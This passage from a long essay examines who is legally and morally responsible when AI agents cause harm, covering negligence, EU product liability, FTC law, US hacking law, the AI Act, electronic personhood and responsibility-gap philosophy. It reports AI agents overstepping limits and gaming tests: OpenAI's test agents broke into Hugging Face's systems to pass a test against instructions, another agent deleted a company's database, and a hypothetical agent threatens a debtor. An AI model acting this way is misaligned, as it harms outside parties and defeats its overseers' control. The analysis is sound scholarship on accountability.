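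A business like PocketOS could struggle to sue for negligence because American courts often refuse such claims when the losses are purely financial. They leave the parties to their contracts, which the vendor usually wrote. This is Nissenbaum's old complaint about ownership without liability, and the problem would be just as serious if AI agents always did exactly what their users asked.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

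Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that anyone was careless or intended harm.

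Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Courts can also help victims with evidence by ordering a company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect. It can also do so if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that the victim would struggle to prove it. The closest a company can come to arguing that the AI acted on its own is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is hard to prove because the company's own ignorance is not enough. Member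 states may also limit this defence.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that they don't use for work. A family could claim if an AI assistant erased its photographs. Even if PocketOS were European, it could not claim for its bookings, because it is a company and the data were for business. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, and a model that OpenAI was testing in-house may not have reached the market. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

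American states have their own product liability rules, and claims about a product's design often resemble negligence claims, since the plaintiff may have to show that a safer design was feasible. Companies have also argued that software is not a product. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The claim did not depend on whether the company meant any harm.

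### What Andrew Ferguson said about tools

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it does consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The penalties are weak, however, because for a first offence the FTC can usually order a company to change its conduct but can't fine it.

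Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, applied this reasoning to AI agents in a speech on 25 September 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody wonders "what do we do about the tool?" In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes the remark and predicts that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do, and what limits applied.

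Zweifel-Keegan also recalls that Ferguson once drew a different conclusion from much the same idea. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, partly because he objected to penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the order at the end of 2025, when Ferguson was chairman. People who call a system a tool may hold its user, its maker or neither responsible, as Maitra and colleagues' examples of companies blaming users also suggest.

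The remark's second weakness is that it concerns a tool that does what it is told. OpenAI had told its agents to use one specified flaw and nothing else, and they attacked Hugging Face anyway. Ferguson thinks the audit trails in such cases show systems following orders, but the records that METR's investigators read don't fit that description. His conclusion could still be right, because a business practice can be unfair even if nobody ordered the harm. If unfairness doesn't require intent to harm, it makes little difference whether the company calls its system a tool or an agent.

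### Why US hacking law requires intent

Whether the AI acted on its own matters much more in criminal law. On 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI. He suggested taking any long report on OpenAI's conduct in July and August and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026) quotes him in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

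As it stands, the report does not admit a crime under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Johnson cites a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time of access, why it was not allowed. No one at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider charges under the current Act.

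A company can be guilty of a crime in the United States if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. But the employee must have a guilty state of mind, and software is not an employee. According to Just Security, crimes typically require knowing or wilful conduct, so the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers from criminal liability.

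Some lawyers think prosecutors could still charge the companies. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, argued in August that a company might be exposed under the Act's recklessness provision if it deliberately disabled safeguards and left a model connected to outside networks. That is a fair description of recklessness, but the provision applies to someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the damage can't make up for the missing intent to gain access. Ballard Spahr also mentions the Act's provision for private lawsuits, but victims can sue only over a violation of the Act, so the missing intent is a problem there too. That provision also expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.

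Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, offered Johnson the more promising argument that only the first company to which this happened can say it didn't know. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, "we can't say that anymore." Companies now know that their agents sometimes break into computer systems, but that doesn't mean anyone knows about a particular break-in, just as a haulage firm doesn't know which of its lorries will crash this year. Kajunju's argument fits recklessness better than intent, and recklessness is not enough for most federal hacking charges.

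Ohm's substitution doesn't always produce a confession either. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details it believed were within the scope of the test. A human tester who made that mistake might well be innocent, because they would not have known the access was unauthorised.

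The Hugging Face break-in shows how one event can create civil liability without a crime. In a negligence case, a court would consider what OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before, such as leaving the monitors off and letting the tests continue after an alarm. A jury could find that careless even if nobody involved wanted the break-in to happen. A hacking prosecution would depend on whether a person intended the access when it took place, and no person did. Similarly, a driver who never has the brakes checked owes compensation to a cyclist they hit but hasn't committed an assault.

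In Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Ohm names negligence, product liability and unfair-practices law as possible routes to a remedy. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology took a harder route by suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law. That law also covers causing someone else's computer to be accessed, but only if the defendant did so knowingly and without permission. The group wants a court order against further intrusions, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

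The hacking law requires intent, so a company that gives a job to software instead of staff removes the only people the law can find guilty. Denying that the software is an agent doesn't close this gap, because then no one intended the access. The gap is the strongest legal support for the critics' fear, though it doesn't depend on the wording of press releases.

Congress could close this gap in several ways without deciding whether machines have minds. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley planned to hold developers accountable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate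 liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ohm would go further and impose strict liability, which requires neither intent nor carelessness, when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

### Does the EU AI Act cover tests inside a company?

The EU's AI Act does not depend on intent, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the office was preparing formal cases, which could open that month or in January.

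Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the model goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers the break-ins, because they began in tests and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had not released.

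There are reasons to doubt that reading. One is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and this test reached Hugging Face's real servers. But that provision is meant for planned trials outside a laboratory, and this was a laboratory test that spread beyond the laboratory. A better argument is that the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before a sale were exempt. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Both sides can quote the preamble, which exempts purely internal uses of a company's own model, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's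 rights.

The answer may also differ between models in the same incident, since a company can test a research model alongside one it already sells. It does not depend on whether the agents acted by themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic avoid fines, it will probably be because the agents started inside a test. The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States has a similar exclusion for structured testing, so legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have tended to assume that the danger begins when a company releases a product.

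### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament considered making some robots legally responsible for the harm they cause. In a resolution on robotics, it asked the Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

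An AI system wouldn't have to be conscious to be a legal person. Companies are legal persons, and nobody thinks they are conscious. Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and defending lawsuits, and legislators can grant all or part of it. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could therefore make robots legal persons, but argue that it shouldn't.

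Bryson and colleagues object that if robots were legal persons, people would use them as liability shields. A delivery firm could register each of its robots as a person and give each a bank account with €5,000. Suppose a robot breaks a pedestrian's spine and the damages come to €500,000. If only the robot is liable, the pedestrian gets €5,000 and the firm buys another robot. The law could require insurance, but then the insurance protects the pedestrian and the robot's personhood adds nothing. Bryson and colleagues also argue that the usual ways of holding people to account don't work on a robot, which has no reason to fear prison or disgrace.

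In a similar case, the International Tin Council, which more than 20 states had set up to keep tin prices steady, ran out of money in 1985 and owed hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the states were not liable for the council's debts, because it was a separate legal person.

Companies also shield their owners, and most countries accept this to encourage investment. Courts can disregard the shield when someone has set up a company to commit fraud. So the shield isn't a decisive objection to every kind of artificial person, but it is a strong objection to this kind, whose main purpose was to pay victims. The Parliament itself changed its position, and its 2020 resolution on AI liability said that AI systems have no legal personality.

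### Duties without rights

Legislators could also give AI agents legal duties but no rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, beginning with core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and that developers build agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent could then break the law even if it owned no property and had no claim to fair treatment.

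There is a good argument that giving AI agents legal duties would make it easier to hold companies liable, though to critics it may sound like another way of blaming the machine. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs only if the employee has done something wrong. Today an AI agent has no legal duties, so it can't do wrong in law and the rule can't apply. If the hacking law applied to agents, the attack on Hugging Face would be a violation, and a legislature could make the organisation running the agents liable for it, as an employer would be. The law would then be close to the document Ohm imagined, with "employee" in place of "agent".

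The proposal depends on courts being able to determine what an agent knew or intended. They might use its written reasoning, and many of OpenAI's agents did write that the attack was out of bounds. But a model's text doesn't always reliably show why it acted, and companies could respond by keeping less of it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) by treating AI systems as agents that have no intentions. They would hold the people and companies behind those systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, that don't depend on anyone's state of mind.

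Employers generally aren't liable when an employee goes off to pursue personal ends, and a company such as OpenAI could also argue that its agents had done this. But courts often hold employers liable even for acts they had forbidden, if the employee was still trying to do the job. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test that OpenAI had set them, so the comparison with employees probably favours the victim.

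In the mock-jury experiment on blame leakage, when people could no longer assign fault to the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user. Duties for AI agents would therefore help victims only if the law assigned the agent's entire share to the company behind it.

### The law of animals

A 2026 proposal would model AI liability on animal law. Animals act on their own, often against their owners' wishes, but courts have never needed to decide what a dog intended when it bit someone. Under the traditional English and American rules, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger pays for the harm it does, however strong the cage. The keeper of a dog or other tame animal is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is dangerous. Many American states, including California, make dog owners pay even for the first bite.

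Kajunju's argument about repeat incidents resembles the traditional rule for dogs. A company could plead ignorance after its agents' first break-in but not after the second. Its plea would also be weaker than a dog owner's, because what it learns about one copy of a model is true of the others. If a company has trained a model to attack computers, a court might treat the model like a tiger and hold the company liable even for the first attack.

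In England and Wales, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits a crime even if they didn't intend it to hurt anyone. A similar offence for AI agents would cover much of what Ohm says the hacking law misses, though imprisoning someone for harm that nobody intended is harder to justify than making them pay for the damage.

The comparison with animals is less helpful when one company builds an agent and another uses it. Animal law mainly holds the keeper liable, and seldom the breeder. A breeder can't do much about a dog after selling it, but the maker of an AI model may keep running it on its own servers, update it every few weeks and see how it behaves for thousands of customers. If legislators applied the same rules to AI, PocketOS would be the keeper of the agent that deleted its database, and Cursor and Anthropic would be the breeders.

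## Does real autonomy leave nobody morally responsible?

Courts can make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner did nothing wrong, but moral blame usually requires fault. A company may not be at fault if its AI system did something that nobody could have controlled or foreseen. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, where it would be unfair to blame any human. If they are right, critics who ask which people are to blame for an AI harm will sometimes get no fair answer.

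### Matthias and the learning lift

The idea comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. Operators control these machines because they can learn from the manual what to expect. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

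Machines that keep learning while they work don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the meeting he misses costs a lot of money. The argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
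2. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to what it encounters after leaving the factory.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Better engineering would not remove the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

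Critics who deny that AI systems are agents still have to answer Matthias, because his argument requires only that people can't predict what a machine will do. It applies even to the lift, which has no desires and which nobody would blame.

The argument's weakness is that its third premise is about particular situations. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers, but he calls this "a different point". For the critics it is the main point, because they blame companies for decisions about what to sell and how to run it. The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because society may need automated diagnosis without needing any one company's product in the state the company released it.

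### Sparrow's robot bomber

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom to try for the war crime, and argues as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin.
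2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what it will choose after learning from experience.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
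5. Using such weapons in war is therefore wrong.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow agrees that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. He thinks a weapon that selects its own targets is different, because nobody but the agent itself can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. But we often hold people responsible for what other autonomous agents do. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, and so is the killer. International law also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and failed to prevent.

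Sparrow compares the robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't be fully responsible for them. He concludes that when child armies fight, nobody is in control. Yet most people would blame a commander *more* for sending children to do the killing. And if, as Sparrow concludes, it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody could be held responsible for its killings, then whoever uses one can be held responsible for that decision.

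The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders lack control over the harm autonomous weapons do. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, cite him for the more general argument that people who deploy a "predictably unpredictable" system are responsible for the harm it does because they could have chosen not to use it. The usual objection is that refusing to use unpredictable machines would mean giving up their benefits, including greater safety overall. But deployers can also use a machine and limit what it has access to, watch what it does and stop it. How much blame they deserve for neglecting these precautions depends on what they knew about the danger.

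### Ten thousand agents

Suppose a firm runs 10,000 AI agents for a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful, such as wiping a customer's files. The firm can truthfully say of any one agent that it will almost certainly do no harm. But across all of them it should expect

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

harmful acts. If the agents fail independently of each other, the chance of a year with no harm at all is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 1 in 22,000. In more than nine years out of ten, there will be between 5 and 15 harmful acts.

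So the firm doesn't know which agents will do harm or which customers will suffer, but it knows to expect roughly ten harms a year. It also has some control over that number. Suppose a check would stop nine out of ten harmful acts. A firm that leaves it out to save money has chosen to allow about nine more harms a year, and each victim can say that the check would probably have protected them.

Matthias rejects this kind of reply in another footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. He is right that the figure can't show which lift will fail. But people can be responsible without being certain about what will happen. A drunk driver who hits someone is responsible, even though they didn't know beforehand whom they would hit, or whether they would hit anyone.

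Knowing about a risk doesn't by itself make the firm blameworthy. If human staff doing the same work would have wiped 50 customers' files, and the firm has taken every reasonable precaution, the ten harms may be nobody's fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar argument about killer robots, comparing them to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes we already know what proper care means for AI. People still disagree about that, whereas engineers largely agree on how much care a bridge requires.

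The calculation also helps to decide whether makers or deployers are responsible. Suppose 10,000 small businesses each have one of the 10,000 agents. Each business faces a 1 in 1,000 risk and might reasonably not think about it, but the company that supplies all the agents should expect about ten of its customers to suffer harm.

### When the calculation fails

Copies of the same model don't fail independently. Suppose all 10,000 agents share a flaw, and in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers it in all of them at once. The average is still ten harmful acts a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 there are none, and in the other year every agent does harm. A firm in this position would expect no harm in any given year and would almost always be right. It would also have no minor failures to learn from. It could still be responsible, as a dam's builders can be if they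 ignored the risk of a very rare flood, but it would be harder to show that it should have known. Real agents are probably somewhere between failing independently and all failing together. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a few refused.

The firm can't do this calculation for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. It can estimate how often its agents wipe files because someone thought to count wiped files. When chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, they checked whether the gases would burn or poison people. Scientists didn't work out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. It is hard to blame the manufacturers for the damage done before then, because they had no probability to multiply and no reason to look for one, but they had much less of an excuse afterwards.

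A company's responsibility for a harm should depend on whether it could have described the danger well enough to know what precaution to take. A critic might reply that a company should always expect *something* to go wrong. That is true, but if it were enough, inventors would be responsible for every consequence of their inventions. OpenAI probably could have described the danger. After the incident with the spreadsheet task in May 2026, it had reason to think that agents with impossible tasks might try to get out. That gave it reason to run its monitors during the tests, whether or not it could predict that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

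A company may also be ignorant because it never looked. Goetze (2022) explains in *Mind the Gap* that philosophers usually hold people responsible for what they should have known as well as what they did know, but disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be to blame without ever realising they were acting wrongly, if their own attitudes and habits explain why they failed to realise it. On Zimmerman's view, managers who had sincerely never thought of testing their agents would be blameless, which would reward them for not thinking. Sher's view avoids this problem because the managers could still be to blame.

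*Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) argues that developers can't separate a neural network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random numbers, uses random batches of data, and ends in one of possibly billions of states that are too complex for people to understand. Developers therefore seem responsible either for everything the network does or for nothing. Søgaard and Stamatiou think human actions raise the same problem, so AI has not created a new responsibility gap.

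They define an event as foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable. By that definition, a harmful act by any particular agent in the example is unforeseeable, but harm by at least one of the 10,000 is almost certain. A firm can therefore be responsible for deciding to run that many agents without a check, even if nobody can tell which of the agents' individual acts are foreseeable.

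### What else can be missing?

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say there is a *culpability gap* when nobody can be blamed, and they describe three other gaps. There is a *moral accountability gap* when, for example, a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis but can't explain it to the patient. There is a *public accountability gap* when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This happened when some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes. An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when people don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent it. For example, a manager might sincerely believe that protecting users' privacy is not her job.

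When an unpredictable machine causes a harm that nobody had thought of, the company may not be to blame, but it can still carry out its other duties, which are to explain what happened, show its records and look for similar dangers in its other products. Gaps in these three kinds of responsibility can also arise with a simple formula, such as the one that set England's exam grades in 2020. Most of what critics want from AI companies falls under these three duties, so most of their demands would still apply even if there were a real culpability gap.

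### Tigard, Goetze and Danaher on harm without fault

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame, and there is still no gap.

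The second half of this argument is too quick. When lightning kills someone, nobody is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility, but nobody built the lightning or earned money from it. Someone who loses their savings to a company's AI agent can reasonably ask the company to answer for it.

Tigard is more convincing about how people hold each other responsible. They hold owners responsible when dogs bite unpredictably, and they demand explanations from people who don't fully understand their own motives. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard treats demanding answers as a way of finding out where responsibility lies. This fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI published most of what is known about its own decisions in August 2026, after Hugging Face's chief executive and others had asked for details. It was easy to say in July that the agents had acted on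 their own, but if everyone had accepted that this left nobody to blame, they would have had less reason to ask.

Goetze accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame, but argues that a system's developers must still take responsibility for what it does. He compares them to parents whose child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. The parents didn't do it, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, other people would think they didn't understand what being a parent involves.

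Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement". It arises when there is no clear line between one's own agency and something else's behaviour. Developers choose a system's training data and rewards and decide when its training is finished, so their choices affect what it does even when they can't predict it. If it causes harm, they owe the victims things like an apology, an explanation or compensation, and they should try to prevent it from happening again. Goetze thinks strict liability can't replace this duty, because an order to pay doesn't settle how to judge the person who pays.

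This is the best of the replies for a harm that nobody had thought of, since it doesn't depend on foresight, but it has two problems. Goetze says the duty is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity. That makes sense for parents, but it implies that an engineer who cares little about the job owes victims less than a devoted colleague does. Companies might also like the idea too much, because "taking responsibility" without being at fault sounds better than admitting negligence. OpenAI's apology to Australia, for example, would have been misleading if it had treated the Medicare break-in as nobody's fault. Moral entanglement should therefore apply only after someone has looked for fault and found none.

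Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. His concern is tragic choices, in which a person has two serious obligations and can't meet both. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them, and may carry the guilt for years. Giving the decision to a colleague only moves the burden, while giving it to a machine could spare everyone. That would work only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the choice.

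Danaher says only that this is *sometimes* a good thing. Even when it is, someone at the hospital has to choose the machine and approve the rule it follows, so the gap would cover individual decisions but not the policy behind them. His argument also gives little help to the companies in this dispute. Nobody had to choose between two victims when PocketOS lost its data or when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and saving money on monitoring is an ordinary business decision.

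### When everyone could see it coming

Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, treats a person and a machine as partners, with the person as the supervisor. Just as managers can be responsible for what their staff do, people can be responsible for what machines do under their supervision and direction, even if they don't control each action. This account works well when one person sets the goal, watches the machine and can stop it. But Vallor and Vierkant report the objection that each human may have contributed so little that punishing any of them would be unfair.

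That problem can arise even if every harm is foreseeable. Suppose a company can stop a harmful agent only if one team raises the alarm and a second team shuts the agent down. Both teams neglect their jobs, and each knows that the other does too. When the agent wipes a customer's files, each team can truthfully say that doing its own job would have changed nothing. Both teams foresaw the harm and could have prevented it together, but neither is responsible if we judge each team only by whether its own neglect made a difference.

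This is a version of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce it without any AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) adds a problem of "many things", because a modern system also has many technical parts that can contribute to a failure.

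Despite its excuse, each team did wrong by neglecting its job, whether or not that made a difference. Their managers don't have that excuse, because they could have made both teams do their work. So the company can be responsible as an organisation even when no single employee made the difference. The philosopher Christian List has suggested that AI systems might be responsible in much the same way as organisations, an idea that *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists among the challenges to Matthias. But unlike companies, today's AI agents have no money of their own to pay victims and can't reorganise the company that runs them.

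Vallor and Vierkant doubt that holding the company responsible is enough. They think the more serious gap is in vulnerability. Blame improves people's behaviour partly because it hurts to face someone they have harmed, and software can't feel that hurt. The people around it often don't either, because large organisations keep them away from the victims. OpenAI, for example, notified Medicare by email, whereas Jer Crane dealt with PocketOS's customers himself.

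A fine would not close this gap, since employees may hardly notice it. Neither would making a junior engineer apologise in public, since they would feel the blame but couldn't change how the company runs its agents. Victims would need to reach the people who can make that change.

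## Do questions about AI agency and human accountability compete?

People who work on the control problem can agree that victims should be able to hold the managers in charge accountable, and still want to know why the machine did what it did. Their main reply to the critics is that what explains and predicts a system's behaviour is a separate question from who must answer for it. Casey Newton relied on this distinction when he described both OpenAI's neglect and its models' initiative. The critics respond that separate questions can still compete if they depend on the same budgets, experts and laws.

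### Explaining a machine without blaming it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics, for example to work out where a dropped phone will land. From the design stance, they assume that a thing works as its maker intended, so they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett's usual example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone can predict its next move from its circuits or code, but a person who knows chess can rule out most of the bad moves by assuming that the computer is trying to win.

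Taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to blaming the computer. In a 1997 essay on HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, Dennett counted the chess computer Deep Blue as an intentional system. But he argued that moral responsibility requires more, including the ability to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals, is useful for today's AI agents because predicting their behaviour from their design often fails. Nobody wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But someone who treated them as trying to pass a test, and as believing that a scorer would check their working, could have predicted that they would look for the scorer. Critics who deny that AI systems are agents may call this just a manner of speaking. The argument would still hold, since even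 a thermostat's behaviour needs an explanation. If a harm can be predicted this way, it is foreseeable, and the company has less of an excuse.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) distinguish being a source of moral harm from being responsible for it. For them, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Such an agent is evil if any of its actions crosses a moral threshold. For a program that sets drug doses, the threshold might be the highest safe dose. The program needs no feelings or free will to cross it, and Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality".

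Whether something qualifies as an agent depends on the level of detail at which people describe it. The rules seem fixed to an engineer looking at a trained network, but they seem to change to someone watching OpenAI's agents learn new methods from each other's notes.

Floridi and Sanders also call a harmful artificial agent "accountable", but they mean only that the harm came from it, not that it has to answer to anyone. They suggest modifying, isolating or deleting harmful agents, which is closer to repair than to punishment. OpenAI isolated the research model that led the attack, but that did not settle what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

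Deborah Johnson, who later wrote about sociotechnical blindness with Mario Verdicchio, objected to this approach in a 2008 paper with Keith Miller. They argued that anyone who describes a computer system without its designers in view has chosen to leave them out. This is a fair warning about how people use such descriptions, but it doesn't make the descriptions false.

### One threat, three explanations

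Suppose a company uses an AI agent to phone people who owe money, and the agent threatens one of them with prison. The table gives three versions of what happened before the call.

| What the managers did | Did the agent do what they intended? | Are they to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| They ordered it to make threats | Yes | Yes |
| They forbade threats, tested the agent for months, monitored its calls and stopped it within minutes | No | Perhaps not |
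| They forbade threats but skipped the tests to start collecting sooner | No | Yes |

The agent may have made the threat for the same reason in the careful company as in the careless one, so even a complete explanation of its behaviour wouldn't show whether the managers were to blame. Knowing that they were to blame also wouldn't show what to fix in the agent. A more obedient agent would not have threatened the careless company's debtor, but it would still have threatened the debtor whom managers had ordered it to threaten.

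The answers still affect each other. Nobody can judge whether the tests were careful enough without knowing how such agents usually fail. If engineers know that agents start to bluff when they can't meet a target, a company that never tested for this was careless, however many months it spent testing. Even if the careful managers are not to blame, they still owe the debtor an explanation, as they would in any responsibility gap.

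### Employees, dogs and children

People already deal with both questions when an employee does something terrible. When the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, newspapers called Nick Leeson a "rogue trader". He had hidden losses that reached £827 million, and he went to prison in Singapore. But Barings had let him run both the trading desk and the office that settled its trades, and investigators criticised its managers for that. A court later banned several of them from running companies.

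Calling Leeson a "rogue" trader did not protect his managers from blame. But the comparison also partly supports the critics, because an employee can bear a real share of the blame, as Leeson did by going to prison, while nobody bears the share that people assign to an AI agent.

When a dog bites someone, explaining its behaviour helps the victim's case against the owner. If the dog bit the postman because uniforms frighten it, and the owner knew about that fear, the owner should have shut it in the kitchen. The comparison with AI fails on evidence. Postmen know roughly what dogs are like, and the neighbours can say whether this one has snapped at people before. OpenAI held nearly all the records of what its agents had done and decided which outsiders could read them, and a company that controls the explanation of a harm has some control over who gets the blame.

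People can agree about why something happened and still disagree about who should pay. If a ten-year-old kicks a football through a neighbour's window, a French court can make the parents pay however well they supervised the child, while an English court will usually require proof that the parents were careless.

A company might also like the comparison with children because parents become less responsible for what their children do as the children become able to answer for themselves. A more capable AI model can do more harm, but it is no more able to apologise to victims or pay them. Its maker therefore can't hand over responsibility as a parent does.

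### Warnings that blame the builders

Many who warn most loudly about uncontrollable AI also blame AI companies most harshly. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the companies' engineers to alchemists, who mixed things without understanding them. The two want an international treaty to stop this work. Yoshua Bengio wrote a 2023 essay on how rogue AI might arise. A year later, he and colleagues argued in *Science* that developers and owners of the most advanced models should be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

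The organisation behind the 2023 pause letter went further. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) uses the claim that AI is hard to control as a premise in an argument for strict liability:

1. The most advanced AI systems are so unpredictable that reasonable care can't remove the danger.
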